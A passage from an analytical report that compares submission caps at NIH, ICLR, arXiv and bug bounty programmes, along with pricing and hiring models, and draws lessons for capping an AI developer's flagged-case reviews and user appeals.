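The limit also does little to spread the work over the year. NIH counts each application in the calendar year of the council meeting that will consider it, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *AI, application limits and updated FAQs*. A scientist could therefore submit all six for the same meeting. Laboratories can also spread applications among more people. UC Davis advises scientists who are likely to reach the limit to consider carefully whom they list as principal investigator on each proposal. Spreading applications this way would leave NIH's reviewers with just as much to read, though it may be a sensible way for colleagues to share work.

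### Limits at machine-learning conferences

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits each author to 20 submissions in its 2027 round. Fewer than 0.2% of its authors submitted more than that the year before. The organisers don't consider 20 a reasonable number for anyone, but they worried that a lower limit at short notice would hurt junior researchers, who can't always control which papers their supervisor joins as an author.

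A second ICLR rule affects more people. New authors may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference in return. In 2026 about a fifth of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, although the organisers say that many were excellent. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted more than one such paper. If each of these authors had submitted two, the rule would have removed about 4% of all submissions.

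*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives a similar figure from a simulated conference whose reviewers disagree about as often as reviewers did in two experiments at NeurIPS, another large conference. The paper compares ICLR's rule for new authors with two stricter limits. One requires at least one author of each paper to have had a paper accepted before, and the other lets each lead author submit only the two papers they rate highest.

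| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewer hours saved | Best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 3.6% | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| A past acceptance required | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 42% in the past year. At that rate, growth would cancel out a 4% reduction in about six weeks and a 24% reduction in about nine months.

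The newest authors make up about 29% of the simulated authors, but the rules based on past acceptance affect them far more than that share would suggest. The model gives newcomers the same range of ability as everyone else, and past acceptance is a poor guide to ability because reviews are so noisy. ICLR's acceptance figures suggest that its no-reviewer papers are weaker on average, so the simulation may exaggerate how many good papers the new-author rule would block. The rule could still hurt a newcomer with two good papers.

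Letting authors choose their two best papers saves the most time, and the papers they drop are worse on average than those they keep. This result depends on the assumption that authors judge their own papers more reliably than a reviewer does. If they don't, the limit would still save the same number of hours but would exclude more of the best papers.

### How a co-author can use up someone else's chance

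Suppose a conference limits each author to 25 papers, and a professor submits 26, each with a different student who has no other submission. The conference has to reject one, so a student loses their only paper because of the professor's total, while the professor still has 25 others.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that, with three or more authors, it is sometimes impossible to bring everyone within the limit without rejecting more of some author's papers than the limit requires. In other cases this can be avoided. If a professor has eleven papers under a limit of ten, and only one has a student co-author, the conference can protect the student by rejecting one of the other ten. Conferences such as CVPR, which had a limit of 25 in 2025, instead rejected papers once an author had registered too many, so the result could depend on the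 order of registration. Cao and colleagues propose choosing rejections so that authors lose a smaller share of their papers. They argue from theory and constructed cases, and there seem to be no published counts of how many junior researchers have lost papers this way.

A conference could also charge less of each author's allowance for a paper with many authors. If it simply divided the charge equally, authors would have a reason to add names. Under an allowance of two, someone who listed four extra people on every paper could submit ten. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes a charge that falls more slowly:

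$$c = r + \frac{1-r}{H}, \qquad H = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1a$$

Here $c$ is the amount deducted from each author's allowance for a paper with $a$ authors. The ratio $r$ is the number of papers someone may submit alone, divided by the most anyone may submit with any number of co-authors. If the limits are 2 alone and 20 with co-authors, $r$ is 0.1. A five-author paper then uses about 0.49 of each author's allowance of two, so each can submit four such papers.

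Shah chose this form so that researchers wouldn't gain from adding co-authors. In a model of academic credit that fits survey data, the lead author of a five-author paper gets 44% of the credit. Under equal division, a researcher could lead ten such papers and get 4.4 units of credit, compared with 2 for writing two papers alone. Shah's rule would allow only four, which would bring less than 1.8. ICLR can't rely on this deterrent because its limit counts every paper in full, and it warns that qualified reviewers may offer to put their names on new authors' papers. It is watching for such arrangements and doesn't allow anyone to add an author after the abstract deadline.

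### An archive's two limits and the end of a bounty

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) describes the rule as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The archive received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Before AI, the volunteer moderators only needed to restrict the few people who submitted far more than anyone could normally write.

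arXiv also lets each submitter have only three active submissions at a time, much like an open-case cap. The two limits complement each other. With the monthly limit alone, someone could send two papers on 31 October and two more on 1 November. The second limit stops the fourth paper until moderators have dealt with one of the others, and it becomes stricter when they fall behind.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the archive has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteers have, and that rejected papers count towards the limit. Counting them makes sense for protecting moderators, who spend time on a paper whether or not they accept it, but an author whose paper is wrongly rejected also loses one of their allowed submissions. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits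 the paper. The *American Journal of Political Science* announced its own cap in November, in *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*. Both limits are too recent for there to be much evidence of their effects.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, have limited submissions based on each person's record. HackerOne, which hosts many of these programmes, lets its customers set a minimum score based on how a person's earlier reports turned out. People below the minimum get a small number of trial reports. This lets newcomers submit reports, but each bad one uses up part of their small allowance.

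The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, went further and stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, said the aim was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, many of them written with AI. Fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability. People can still report flaws. Unlike a limit per person, ending payments targets the incentive to submit, but honest researchers lose their payment too.

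### Charging for reviewers' time

Counting submissions treats a short report and a 120-page patent application as the same amount of work. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito proposes weighting each submission by the time it is likely to take, estimated from features that software can count, such as the claims, pages and cited references in a patent application. The system divides each count by the usual number for the field, treats anything below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the usual number of all three would score $2\times2\times2=8$.

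Submitters would wait instead of paying a fee, since a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others. In Naito's example, the applicant with a score of 8 waits 16 hours at an office that checks their identity at the start and end. Naito offers this only as proof that such a system is possible and doesn't recommend it, partly because it would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away. It would also deter only low-value submissions. If an application were worth $10,000 to someone whose time was worth $30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours to deter them.

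Patent fees offer some evidence on pricing. Naito cites research which found that applicants filed fewer claims after the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra ones in 2008, but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but charge little for length. People respond to a price by changing whatever they are charged for, which may not reduce the work. If an AI developer charged by the length of a flagged conversation, users might start new conversations more often, leaving reviewers to piece them together.

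### Whether hiring only postpones overload

Naito's argument against relying on hiring assumes that the work grows by a constant percentage while the team grows by a constant number of people. If the work grows at a rate $g$ a year, the team can initially do $s$ times the work it receives, and hiring adds a fraction $a$ of the original team each year, overload begins at the time $t$ when

$$(1+g)^t = s(1+at)$$

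The left side eventually exceeds the right, however large $s$ and $a$ are. For the example team of ten at 80% utilisation, $s$ is 1.25. If flagged cases grow by 30% a year and the team hires no one, it is overloaded after about ten months. Hiring two reviewers a year delays this to about two years and three months.

But overload never comes if the team also grows by 30% a year, as Naito's own mathematics shows. The team would need 13 reviewers after one year, 37 after five and 138 after ten. NIH depends on a public budget and conferences depend on volunteers, so neither can easily grow this fast. An AI company whose revenue grows with its traffic may be able to afford it, because the cost of review per user would stay the same. Large teams can also work at higher utilisation, so hiring could lag slightly behind traffic. The main obstacles would be finding and training suitable people. For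 a company like this, whether hiring prevents overload or only postpones it depends on how fast the company plans to hire.

The case for limits has a similar gap, because Naito assumes that a limit on each submitter eventually stops total submissions from growing. In the simulation, the total can at most double. That would be true if the same people kept submitting, but a limit per person doesn't prevent growth from new people. If an AI developer's flagged cases grow by 30% a year because its user base does, a cap that removes 24% of cases postpones overload by about a year, and then growth continues as before.

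The simulated benefit was modest even with the favourable assumption. In the median run, load exceeded capacity after five years with hiring alone and after eight with limits and pricing added. By the tenth year, half of the demand was above capacity even with limits and pricing. If submitters learned to get round the pricing within about six years, the combination kept load within capacity for longer than hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. Naito chose the ranges for growth and evasion without data from any institution that has tried the system.

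### What carries over to flagged cases

The limits at NIH and ICLR reduced the review load only slightly, but an open-case cap at an AI developer could reduce it more. Even with AI, few scientists want to send dozens of applications under their own name, so most of the load comes from people who are well below the limit. One account that runs hundreds of agents could have a much larger share of an AI developer's flagged cases. If it does, a cap that affects 0.2% of users could greatly reduce the load.

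A bigger difference is that scientists choose which papers to submit, while users don't choose what the software flags. The simulated two-paper limit loses few of the best papers mainly because scientists can pick their best two. The cases that fill a user's cap are just the first to arrive and may be the least important. An AI developer also couldn't expect users to respond to a limit by sending better cases, as ICLR hopes prolific laboratories will.

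Past records are harder to use fairly in AI safety review than in bug bounty programs, because a bug hunter with a poor score chose to send the reports that earned it, while an AI user's record may consist of a classifier's mistakes. Only flags that a reviewer has upheld are comparable to a rejected bug report.

Evasion is also easier for AI users. A scientist who adds names to a paper has to share the credit, and one who wants a colleague to submit it has to find someone willing. Shah's rule works because extra authors dilute the reward, but an AI user who opens extra accounts doesn't have to share anything. Limits are therefore probably easier to evade at an AI developer than experience with named scientists suggests.

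Arbuzov and colleagues propose that one author of each conference submission serve as a reviewer, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. In their simulation, a redesign that included this rule needed a little over half of today's reviewing hours. AI developers can't use this remedy, because they wouldn't ask a suspected fraudster to judge other people's flagged conversations, and other users have a right not to have strangers read theirs.

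Appeals are the part of safety review most like a grant application or a paper, because the person chooses to submit and has to identify the account they want back. A developer could borrow arXiv's second limit and allow one open appeal per restriction, adding later messages to the same case. The user would lose little, and reviewers would read the conversation once instead of once per message. But it would be a mistake to copy the rule that rejected submissions count towards a monthly total, because a user whose first appeal was wrongly refused would have to wait to challenge that decision.
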